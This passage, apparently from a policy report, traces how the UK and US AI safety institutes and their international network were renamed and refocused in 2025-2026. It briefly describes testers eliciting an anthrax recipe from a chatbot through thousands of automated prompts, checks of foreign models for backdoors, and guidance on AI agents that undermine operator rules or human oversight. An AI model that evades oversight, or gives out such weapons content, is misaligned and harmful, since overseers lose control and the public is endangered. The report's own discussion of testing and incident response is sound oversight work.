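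Kyle's answer that other programmes dealt with bias only partly answers this. As he described them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the assurance work help organisations to build and adopt AI responsibly. Neither involves testing the most advanced models for bias before their release, which only the institute had the access to do. The institute had apparently done little of this testing previously, so the strongest part of Birtwistle's complaint is that a commitment was broken.

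Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the American research group AI Now, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She argued that such models are a security risk because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and may extract sensitive data from them. She feared that officials might give these systems a "clean chit" in the name of security after superficial checks, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

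Kyle had described the defence laboratory's role as assessing risks, including the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced models, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. He did not give the institute any power to approve military systems. The institute has also published findings critical of the companies' models. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, in an article also published by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. This is good evidence about models on public sale, but it cannot settle Khlaaf's worry about military uses, because the public would be unlikely to see those tests. Her point about independence also stands, since the institute still relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

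Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, makes a broader criticism in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She credits Britain with creating the first such institute and helping to build scientific agreement on AI risk, but accuses it of a "sharp turn" away from safety in 2025 to match American priorities. As evidence she cites Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, the renaming, and changes of wording on the institute's website, where "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" and references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to "individual welfare" disappeared.

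Her evidence on wording is persuasive, and it is consistent with the institute's list of posts, which has none about unequal outcomes since the renaming. Two of her conclusions go too far. She writes that the British and American bodies "now focus only on security risks", meaning the protection of AI systems from outside threats. That is close to the government's own 2023 definition, but the institute also studies persuasion, self-replication and sabotage by AI agents. She also thought that its new research agenda, published in May 2025, left little room for research on human influence and societal resilience, but the institute published on both afterwards and still listed them among its seven example research areas in mid-2026. Three of the other five (alignment, control and autonomy) were about how models behave.

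Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release of 14 February that "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". The tests of May 2024 largely support this, because the institute was checking whether models could help with weapons and hacking long before Kyle's speech. But his account leaves out parts of the early programme that fit "security" badly, such as the study of whether people want AI to seem human and the grants for systemic safety. It also leaves out the work on bias that ministers had promised and then withdrew.

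The institute's work in the seven months between Labour's election victory and the renaming also suggests that the change of government did not redirect it. During that time it invited companies to a conference on their safety frameworks, opened the systemic safety grants and planned its safety cases on loss of control. Labour ministers left the agenda largely unchanged until the renaming, when they made marginal changes to it.

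### What the change meant for the network

None of Kyle's three texts mentions the network. In the press release, he spoke of protecting British citizens "and those of our allies". In the statement to Parliament, he promised that the institute's research would be "shared with our allies" and called for the democratic world to rally together. His letter to Onwurah does not mention partners abroad.

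"Allies" is a narrower group than the network. If Britain shares security results only with its intelligence partners, as Adan and colleagues had expected governments might, few members will see them. Its closest such partnership, the Five Eyes, includes three of the network's other nine members (the United States, Canada and Australia) but not Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France or the European Union. Sharing results this narrowly would conflict with inclusion, one of the network's four priorities.

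A security remit makes it easier to agree on what to test. Governments disagree much less about whether a model should help someone break into a hospital's computers than about what counts as bias or acceptable speech, subjects to which the American government was openly hostile after January 2025. The network's joint test of AI agents in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, which all fitted the new British remit. In July 2026, Britain and the American institute published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

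The results of such tests are harder to share, however. The New York Times described the institute's testers sending a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The testers report such weaknesses to the developer, which then tries to fix them. Circulating the full method among ten governments would increase the chance of a leak, and a member without its own access to the model could do little with the details.

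Britain can share its methods more freely than its findings, and the institute has shared methods under both names. It published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024, and DSIT now calls Inspect an "international reference point". In June 2026 the institute released parts of the research software behind its tests. Sharing these tools suits a network that has moved towards measurement, and it helps the smaller members, which would otherwise have to build their own.

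For anything more sensitive, Britain has preferred bilateral agreements. Its April 2024 agreement with the United States covered sharing access to models and exchanging staff, which the network's founding texts do not. In May 2026 it signed a similar but more modest agreement with Australia's new AI Safety Institute on joint research and staff exchanges, as ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported. A joint statement with Germany followed in June. This preference predates the renaming, though it fits Kyle's promise to "allies". Britain has less to share when its own access is uncertain, as it was in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

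By the end of 2026, with Britain now the Network Coordinator, its government was again addressing a wider audience. On 30 November, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of the institute "to other countries" to help make frontier models safe. He did not limit the offer to allies. The announcement does not mention the network either. Burnham tied his hopes for an international agreement on AI safety to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Kenya and Singapore belong to the network but not to the G20.

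## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most of the technical work continued, including voluntary tests of American companies' models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities. But Lutnick also told the center to resist foreign regulation of American technology, which is hard to reconcile with membership in a network that includes the European Union's regulator. The center had greater setbacks in 2026, when the White House removed a director after a few days and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. Its name and official duties did not change during those months, so the renaming does not explain these events.

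### Lutnick's six duties

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director and the network's first chair, had left by June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example, and the complaint fits US AISI badly because the institute had no regulatory power. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

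The department described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing commercial AI systems, and gave it six duties. The table compares these duties with the mission statement that the network's members issued in November 2024.

| Duty | What CAISI is to do | Fit with the 2024 mission statement |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Write best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help industry develop voluntary standards | Good, though limited to security |
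| Voluntary testing | Sign agreements with developers; lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" to national security | Good |
| Comparison with rivals | Assess American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Partial |
| Foreign threats | Look for backdoors, hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Partial |
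| Work with other agencies | Develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Neutral; a domestic matter |
| Representation abroad | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; ensure American dominance of international standards | Poor |

CAISI's duty to test models under voluntary agreements continued the institute's existing work. The institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, a month after their test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the AI Security Institute. The network's members had planned to agree on testing practices and possibly to exchange findings, and CAISI could still do both. The limit to "unclassified" evaluations should make its results easier to share.

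The department did not define "demonstrable risks", but gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The phrase suggests dangers that a tester can show in an existing model, rather than ones that researchers predict for later models. All three examples had been part of the institutes' work from the start. The department did not mention loss of control, and it referred to "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. In Britain, Peter Kyle had told Parliament in February that risks might come from the models themselves. Because the department introduced its examples with "such as", CAISI could still study risks of that kind, and it later did.

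The center's duties concerning foreign AI systems fit the network's plans to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Other members also want to know whether a Chinese model has a backdoor, a hidden way to control it or get into a system that uses it. Britain had said it would test models from every country. But "the state of international AI competition" concerns American advantage, and the other members had not joined the network to help assess it.

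The conflict is clearest in CAISI's duty to represent American interests abroad. The network includes a regulator, the EU AI Office. CSIS had counted contact with that office as a benefit of membership, and CAISI could still use the network for it, but CAISI's officials now had instructions to treat another member's rules as a potential threat. If the members agreed on how to interpret a test, European regulators might use that method to judge an American model, so CAISI had a reason to keep joint guidance narrow and technical.

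Lutnick's aim of "U.S. dominance of international AI standards" also differs from the hope of his predecessor, Gina Raimondo, that like-minded societies would write the rules for AI. The aim does not contradict the network's mission statement, which does not cover international standards, but it fits poorly with the members' efforts to find shared approaches.

None of the six duties corresponds to the network's priority of inclusion. The department did not mention the network or any allied institute, but the members had worded their plans so loosely that the omission broke no promise.

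### The AI Action Plan and NIST's consortium

In July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan that Vance had mentioned in Paris. Among other things, it called for the government to plan for failures of AI systems that affect critical services or infrastructure (quoted in Raunak and Cihon's 2026 NIST slides, *AI Incident Management*). The plan also called for NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks would cover AI.

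Although the administration was hostile to the word "safety," it gave its center the safety task of monitoring incidents, which the network's members had left out of their mission statement.

NIST held a workshop on AI incident response in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update its main guidance on responding to computer security incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Workshop participants warned that failures of AI agents might develop faster than human responders could react.

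The Action Plan also recommended that NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advised on measurement, work with industry on methods that would "promote the development of AI". NIST cited this recommendation when it renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026, FedScoop reported. The consortium had grown from about 200 members in 2024 to about 280, and existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new terms.

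It is hard to tell what the new name changed, because NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or results. The plans for the reorganised consortium do not seem to abandon work on risk. Its six task groups include groups on risks, on chemical and biological security, and on the bias and limitations of generative tools. Britain had dropped bias from its institute's remit in 2025. By autumn 2026 the consortium also had a "Task Group 8" on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, none of which was a separate subject in May.

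### What the center has published

CAISI's reports on methods were closely related to the network's subject, measurement. NIST (2026) drew on three CAISI workshops and a research review to describe how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking. In another report, NIST argued that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model to analyse test results. NIST also lists CAISI's agreements with two outside bodies, one to support the evaluation of AI tools that federal agencies may buy and the other for research with the nonprofit OpenMined. The same list includes the network's key practices and open questions on evaluation, which NIST published on its site.

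Under its duty to assess foreign systems, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, in April 2026. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. In July, CAISI and the AI Security Institute evaluated Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

All the model evaluations that NIST displayed on its news page and the center's page in November 2026 covered Chinese systems, whereas US AISI's published evaluations in late 2024 had covered American ones. The change has some advantages for the network, because other institutes can download an open model and check the center's results. They cannot do this with a closed model unless its developer gives them access. But the most capable models came from American companies, and most members could not test those themselves.

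### Directors who left in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis from a publication that covers AI policy. His work at Anthropic was probably the reason. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for the company, with which the administration was in dispute.

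His successor, Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim. If so, the instability came less from Fall's departure than from the failure to find a permanent director after Burns.

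Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while he looked for a candidate. He was still doing both jobs in November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The technical staff changed less than the directors, although the Associated Press mentions departures. In July, Transformer wrote that the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. It called Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, the center's "head of AI safety", so one of its most senior researchers apparently still had "safety" in his title more than a year after Lutnick's announcement.

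### The halt to public assessments

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that in June 2026 officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It also reports that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security, and that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

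The dispute involved more than a conflict between safety and innovation. OpenAI had a commercial interest in fast releases, but it wanted the government to preserve and strengthen CAISI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that an overzealous testing process would slow deployment, whoever ran it. Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing and wanted to keep the results from the public in the meantime.

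The same sources said that the White House had instructed CAISI to remove a May announcement of its agreements to work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Transformer also reported that the Commerce Department took it down without explanation. The agreements themselves seem to have survived, since Reuters wrote in July that the center worked with Microsoft and xAI. The removal concealed little, because Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes its partnerships with both the American and British bodies, and the British institute still lists its own on its website.

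CAISI continued to test models in private, according to the Journal's sources and two of Transformer's. Transformer reports that the center apparently tested Anthropic's newest models days before the administration used export controls to block them, but that its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders had more influence.

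CAISI's assessments of American models seem to have disappeared from public view. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", and that members of Congress had started asking why in August. The first claim is too broad, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July and CAISI completed its work on GLM-5.2 after that model's release in mid-June. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not mention, but neither the public nor most of the network would know.

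The center also published guidance in autumn 2026 on a subject Lutnick had left out. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents, during training or testing, undermine the operator's rules or human oversight without being instructed to. Companies should watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. The center wrote the practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks.

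Like its British counterpart, the center had a security remit and began working on loss of control as AI agents started causing incidents. It drew on its own tests of advanced models, so it could share some of what it had learned as general advice without publishing any one company's results.

### A third name and the White House

President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the official term for AI in every executive agency, as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute noted in its weekly digest (ASPI, 2026). NIST complied quickly. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a modification date of 30 September 2026. CAISI became CAISSI soon afterwards.

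The center kept the same duties. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* differs from the June 2025 list in only two ways. It changes "AI" to "SI", and it replaces two mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with general references to NIST staff.

In June 2025 Lutnick announced a new name and new duties together, a few months after a change of president, so nobody can separate the effects of the three changes. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, makes the first easier to judge because the center's duties stayed the same. Between April and July 2026 the center lost two directors and, reportedly, its freedom to publish, though neither its name nor its duties changed. White House wishes explain these events far better than the center's name does.

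The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CNA had reported in October that officials from the center would move to the White House, but the Associated Press described only an informal arrangement. The center's page still has a NIST address. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

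Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that Clayton's appointment showed the administration treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive branch to decide in secret. In his view, this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. That might help American companies and agencies, but it would do little for the network if the findings stayed inside the White House.

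The administration's reliance on voluntary promises is another problem. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under an agreement that provides for external audits. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing would then have.

### Money and legal status

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 and says that Britain's institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer's figure is higher because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to the $10 million that Congress provides. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

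Congress had also provided $10 million for 2024/25, when the institute still had "safety" in its name. Its base funding had not changed since then, despite Lutnick's renaming and the rapid progress of AI models.

No law sets out the center's duties, so a Commerce secretary can rewrite them by press release, as Lutnick did. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on its findings. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House science committee in June 2026, would write the center's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a larger bill that would authorise $100 million, but the AI publication Transformer gave it little chance of passing in the current Congress.

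A legal mandate would also matter to the network's other members, who now cooperate with a body whose purpose, leader and freedom to publish depend on the president's officials.

### Continuity or changed priorities

Observers disagreed from the start about how much Lutnick had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the decision a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and a sign of bipartisan support. He pointed to the focus on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models. He added that lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

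A month later, Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that "language is never neutral" in AI governance. He saw the new name as a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards putting innovation, speed and global competitiveness above all else.

Later events support what Carson said about the center's technical work. The center kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, worked with more companies than in 2024, and wrote guidance about agents that escape control. Carson was also right to warn about resources and authority.

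Carvao correctly predicted that public accountability would suffer, but was mostly wrong about why. It suffered a year later because officials wanted tighter security control over models. By then the administration had blocked Anthropic's newest models and delayed one of OpenAI's, which a government that put speed above everything else would not have done. The new name itself was therefore closer to the housekeeping Carson described.

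Carvao's reading does fit the center's international role from the first day. Raimondo's idea was that countries would write the rules together. Lutnick replaced it with a duty to protect American companies from other countries' rules, and in autumn 2026 NIST copied that duty almost word for word onto the center's new page.

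## The network changes its chair and its name

Six weeks after Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute, the network's directors met in Vancouver. They chose Oliver Ilott, the director of UK AISI, as their next chair, but did not approve British and American proposals to take "safety" out of the network's name. In early December 2025 the members met again in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over the leading role there, with the title "Network Coordinator" instead of chair.

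The two national renamings led the network to change its name, because each government wanted the network to match its institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected in July. The head of South Korea's institute defended the new name in December, but no published account explains how the members overcame the objections. The renamings had little to do with the change of leadership, which began when the first chair left soon after Donald Trump took office.

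### Five months without a chair

Elizabeth Kelly, the director of US AISI and the network's first chair, left the institute on 5 February 2025, a year after her appointment. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she wrote on LinkedIn that the institute's mission "remains vital to the future of AI innovation". Trump had been in office for about two weeks, and his plans for the institute were still unclear. The South China Morning Post's *Head of US AI Safety Institute to leave as Trump shifts course* described her as a face of American AI policy abroad.

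Kelly, the network's first chair, left nine days before Britain renamed its institute and four months before the United States renamed its own, so neither renaming can have caused the departure.

The members began discussing a successor almost immediately. *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, an article in the South Korean publication THE AI, says that the directors formally raised the need for a new chair at the Paris summit and that Ilott expressed interest. The article places the summit in May instead of February, so its details call for some caution. If it is right about Ilott, he expressed interest a few days before Peter Kyle dropped "safety" from the name of Ilott's institute.

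Sources differ on who held the chair for the rest of the year. THE AI reported that the post had been vacant since Kelly's resignation, although the United States kept its status as "chair country". Yoo (2025) wrote in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that Britain would take over the leadership from the United States after November, which implies that the Americans still held it. Slides by the Korean AI Safety Institute help to reconcile the two accounts, because they list the United States as the chair country but the individual chairs as undecided from the Paris summit until July. Apparently the network had both a chair country and a post for an individual chair, and the individual post was empty for those five months.

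The gap between chairs did little visible damage. Yoo (2025) interviewed Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, in late February for *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says*. Kim expected the uncertainty to last a few more months, but thought the network was in less danger than it seemed and pointed out that it had carried out its planned events. The Korean slides date the third joint test, led by Singapore and Britain, from April to July, so the members ran it while the network had no chair.

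### The choice of Oliver Ilott

The Vancouver meeting took place in mid-July, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the British and American renamings had caused speculation about the network's direction. The delegates planned to discuss future research and share results from the network's three areas of joint work: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of AI systems, and risk assessment for the most advanced systems. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, every member except Kenya sent a representative.

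THE AI reported that the directors settled on Ilott there, with his term to begin in November, a year after the launch. Kim said they chose him because Britain had led joint testing in several areas. Britain had the largest institute and was already organising much of the work, so it was an obvious candidate whatever its institute was called. The South Koreans opposed changing the network's name, but they publicly welcomed Ilott as chair even though his institute had just changed its own name.

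Ilott changed jobs before his term was due to start, becoming interim Director General for Artificial Intelligence at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in August 2025. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists the post's responsibilities as "AI opportunities" and the AI Security Institute. He therefore still oversaw the institute but no longer ran it, and he was now also responsible for promoting the use of AI.

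Adam Beaumont, from GCHQ, replaced him as the institute's head in September. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's ties with British intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a step towards security and defence and "away from safety", in line with changes at similar institutes elsewhere. By then Kyle, who had renamed the institute, had also left the department after a government reshuffle.

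In October, Kim still expected Britain to take over the leadership and co-host the San Diego meeting (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). But when the UK government announced the meeting's results on 9 December, it mentioned neither Ilott nor a chair, so it is unclear whether he ever served in the post the directors had chosen him for.

### Whether a coordinator has less authority than a chair

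The British government wrote that the United Kingdom "now takes on a Network Coordinator role as part of the changes", and that this meant "helping shape" work on measuring AI systems. It did not list any powers or explain why the title had changed since July. "Coordinator" sounds more modest than "chair", because a chair presides over a group and can speak for it, while a coordinator organises work that others have agreed to do.

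American officials have not drawn attention to the British role. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* stated that CAISI had founded the network and hosted the San Diego meeting, but did not mention a British co-host there or that Britain was now coordinating the network. It also gives CAISI too much credit for the founding, since the ten members issued the founding statement together and CAISI did not yet have that name.

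The difference in authority between chair and coordinator is probably small in practice, because the members' founding texts gave the chair no powers and its most visible function was to convene meetings. After Kelly left, the Americans kept the title for most of 2025 but sat out the third joint test. The coordinator, the UK AI Security Institute, has had a more definite job. In its account of the San Diego talks, it undertook to lead the members in turning their shared conclusions into detailed guidance during 2026, and they completed their first document by July.

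The new arrangement also depends less on one person. When Kelly resigned, the network took five months to choose another chair. When Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, Britain kept its role without a new election, because the role belonged to the country. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), his successor is Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who helped set up the institute. He is the third person to run it in about a year, so a role tied to the institute's director would have changed hands twice.

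This may explain the new title, but politics could explain it too. Replacing an American chair with a British one at a meeting in California would have made the loss of American leadership obvious. A new, more technical role avoided a direct handover. The governments have given neither reason, and there is too little public evidence to choose between them.

Britain now leads the network through UK AISI. The institute described itself as coordinator "in 2026", which suggests a one-year term, and did not say how the members would choose the next coordinator. The United States has more influence over the content of the network's work than its lack of a title implies. NIST said that the consensus from San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. According to UK AISI, the network's July 2026 document builds "most notably" on a NIST publication.

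### The proposal that failed in Vancouver

THE AI gives the fullest account of the disagreement over the name. The United States wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards", and Britain wanted to replace it with "Security", each following the name of its own institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the existing name, and the directors put off a final decision until San Diego.

The new national names directly affected the network, because without them neither government would have had a reason to propose these words. They also explain part of the resistance. The three objectors all had bodies called AI safety institutes, so "security institutes" or "standards institutes" would have been the wrong name for most of the network's members. Canada also had an AI safety institute, but THE AI does not mention it among the objectors. The positions of Australia, France, Kenya and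 the European Union are also not public.

Other accounts broadly agree but leave out the names. Kim told MLex on 24 July that the members had discussed a renaming but had not approved it because some of them objected. Rachovitsa, writing about two weeks before the San Diego meeting, said the network had "rejected" a British and American proposal. If THE AI is right that the members planned to return to the question, "postponed" would have been more accurate.

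The objectors wanted to protect safety research as well as keep the word "safety" in the network's name. Rachovitsa quotes the head of South Korea's institute as saying, in response to the tensions over British and American policy, that "We are doing science – and safety risks don’t suddenly disappear". He also told MLex that the directors had agreed in Vancouver to keep working together on safety research despite their governments' different approaches. For the objectors, keeping "safety" in the name was compatible with keeping the British and American governments, which disliked the word, in the network.

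### From refusal to agreement

Five months later the members approved a name containing none of the three disputed words. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the decision on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, based on a draft document that described the change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. UK AISI issued a statement the same day, and the government published its press release the next morning.

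Kim again gave MLex the South Korean view, saying that the new name was mainly meant to bring the network's priorities into line with rapid changes in AI since its launch (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). Yoo also reports that the change followed "UK-led calls" to move away from the old label. After failing to get "security" into the name, Britain seems to have kept pressing to remove "safety".

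Kim's explanation is incomplete. AI had certainly advanced since November 2024, but faster progress could just as easily be a reason to keep "safety" in the name. In October he had told MLex that the institutes were turning from theoretical threats posed by the underlying models to security risks such as malicious use. That shift would have supported the British proposal of July, which his institute had opposed, but it does not explain the choice of "measurement". Kim gave a reason for the change of priorities, but he did not explain why the members chose those words or why his institute ended its opposition.

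Britain and the United States had evidently found language that suited them both before they went to San Diego. In September 2025 they had promised to develop the partnership between their two institutes. Transformer quotes their plans to work on best practices in "metrology and standards development for AI models" and to improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do. Metrology is the science of measurement. Three months later the network adopted a name with "measurement" and "science" in it, and the British government described its purpose as measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI.

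American officials could also use the word "measurement" under either president. NIST is the American government's measurement agency, and according to FedScoop, it set up its consortium in 2024 to get advice on measurement standards for AI safety. The Trump administration changed the consortium's purpose to promoting AI development.

The objectors could accept the new name for a different reason. Their institutes could keep their own names and go on studying safety, since testing a model for dangerous abilities is a kind of measurement. The members also dropped the word "Institutes", so the network is now named after a subject rather than a type of organisation. This suits the EU AI Office, which is a regulator, and members such as Kenya that had no safety institute when the network began. No government has confirmed that these considerations led to the agreement, but they make it easier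 to understand than Kim's comments do.

### The texts of 2024 and 2025

The table compares the launch mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) with the British announcement of 9 December 2025.

| | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To "advance AI safety" | To build shared approaches to "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI" |
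| What members want to understand | "AI safety risks and mitigations" | Capabilities |
| Risk and harm | The reason for cooperating | Neither word occurs |
| Testing | Common best practices, possibly with joint tests and exchanges of findings | Best practices; no mention of joint tests |
| Inclusion | One of four priorities, with help for countries at all levels of development | Not a priority; benefits "for everyone" |
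| Trust | One word in a list with safety, security and inclusivity | A condition for the adoption of AI and the "foundation of progress" |
| Economic aims | "Enormous opportunities"; "responsible innovation" | Adoption, innovation, jobs and business growth |
| Uses of "safety" | 15 | 2, both in the network's old name |

The two texts partly overlap. Both are about advanced AI, and in both the members want a shared understanding of it based on science and common ways of testing it. The members had also praised its opportunities in 2024.

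Between 2024 and December 2025, the members' main interest shifted from the risks of AI and how to reduce them to what AI systems can do. The two overlap, because a model's ability to help build a weapon is both a capability and a risk. But an evaluator can measure how well a model translates contracts or writes advertisements without considering harm. The new name's "measurement, evaluation and science" describes only how the members work, so it no longer gives them a reason to choose some measurements over others, as "safety" did.

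Mitigation, the work of reducing a risk once it has been found, disappeared as well. As recently as July 2025, when the Australian department pledged its support for the network's mission, it wrote that it would continue to suggest solutions to the risks of advanced AI to minimise harm. Measurement ends when the tester has a reliable result, and someone else has to decide whether that result is bad and what to do about it.

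The British government also changed the role of trust. In the announcement, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the network's mission was "to make trust the foundation of progress". The government said that public trust is vital to adoption, which brings new jobs and helps businesses grow. Unlike safety, which is a property of an AI system, trust is an attitude of its users. Good tests should raise trust in a sound system and lower it in a faulty one. If the purpose is to encourage adoption, alarming results become awkward, although UK AISI has continued to publish them.

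The announcement was inconsistent about how much had changed. Its summary line described a "re-focus", which implies a new direction, but in its opening sentence the members committed to "re-double their shared focus" on the science of evaluation, as if they were doing more of the same. The announcement also applied the new purpose to the past, saying that the members had come together in November 2024 to measure and evaluate capabilities. This is a selective account of the founding text, which does not contain the word "measurement".

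The two documents are only partly comparable, because ten governments agreed on the mission statement, while the British government alone wrote the announcement, for the press, and press announcements tend to emphasize jobs. The British government did not say that the members had replaced the mission statement. The announcement is better compared with the American fact sheet from the 2024 launch, where NIST described the network's goal as a scientific basis for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". American officials were therefore already promoting the network in terms of trust and innovation under Biden, but they put "safe" and "secure" first, and a year later the British government used neither word.

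Later texts make the press office a less likely explanation for the scarcity of the word "safety". In February 2026 the network published its conclusions from San Diego on UK AISI's website, for readers interested in testing methods, and the word appears in them only as part of the network's old name. The members also listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how what a tester measures could lead to real-world harm. Participants pointed out that some evaluations, such as scores on public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

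That is a reasonable point about method, but it shows how far the members' assumptions had moved. In 2024 they took it for granted that they were testing for risks. Fifteen months later they had agreed that every evaluation needs a clear objective, but not that the objective should relate to harm.

### Retreat or compromise

Critics can see the network's new name as part of a wider retreat from AI safety. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) lists the British and American renamings and the changing titles of the AI summits. It attributes each change to a separate cause but finds that all of them move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release as the main public aim. The network's renaming fits that list. Rachovitsa goes further and accuses Britain and the United States of erasing the vocabulary and expertise of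 AI safety. She notes that NIST told scientists working with CAISI to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

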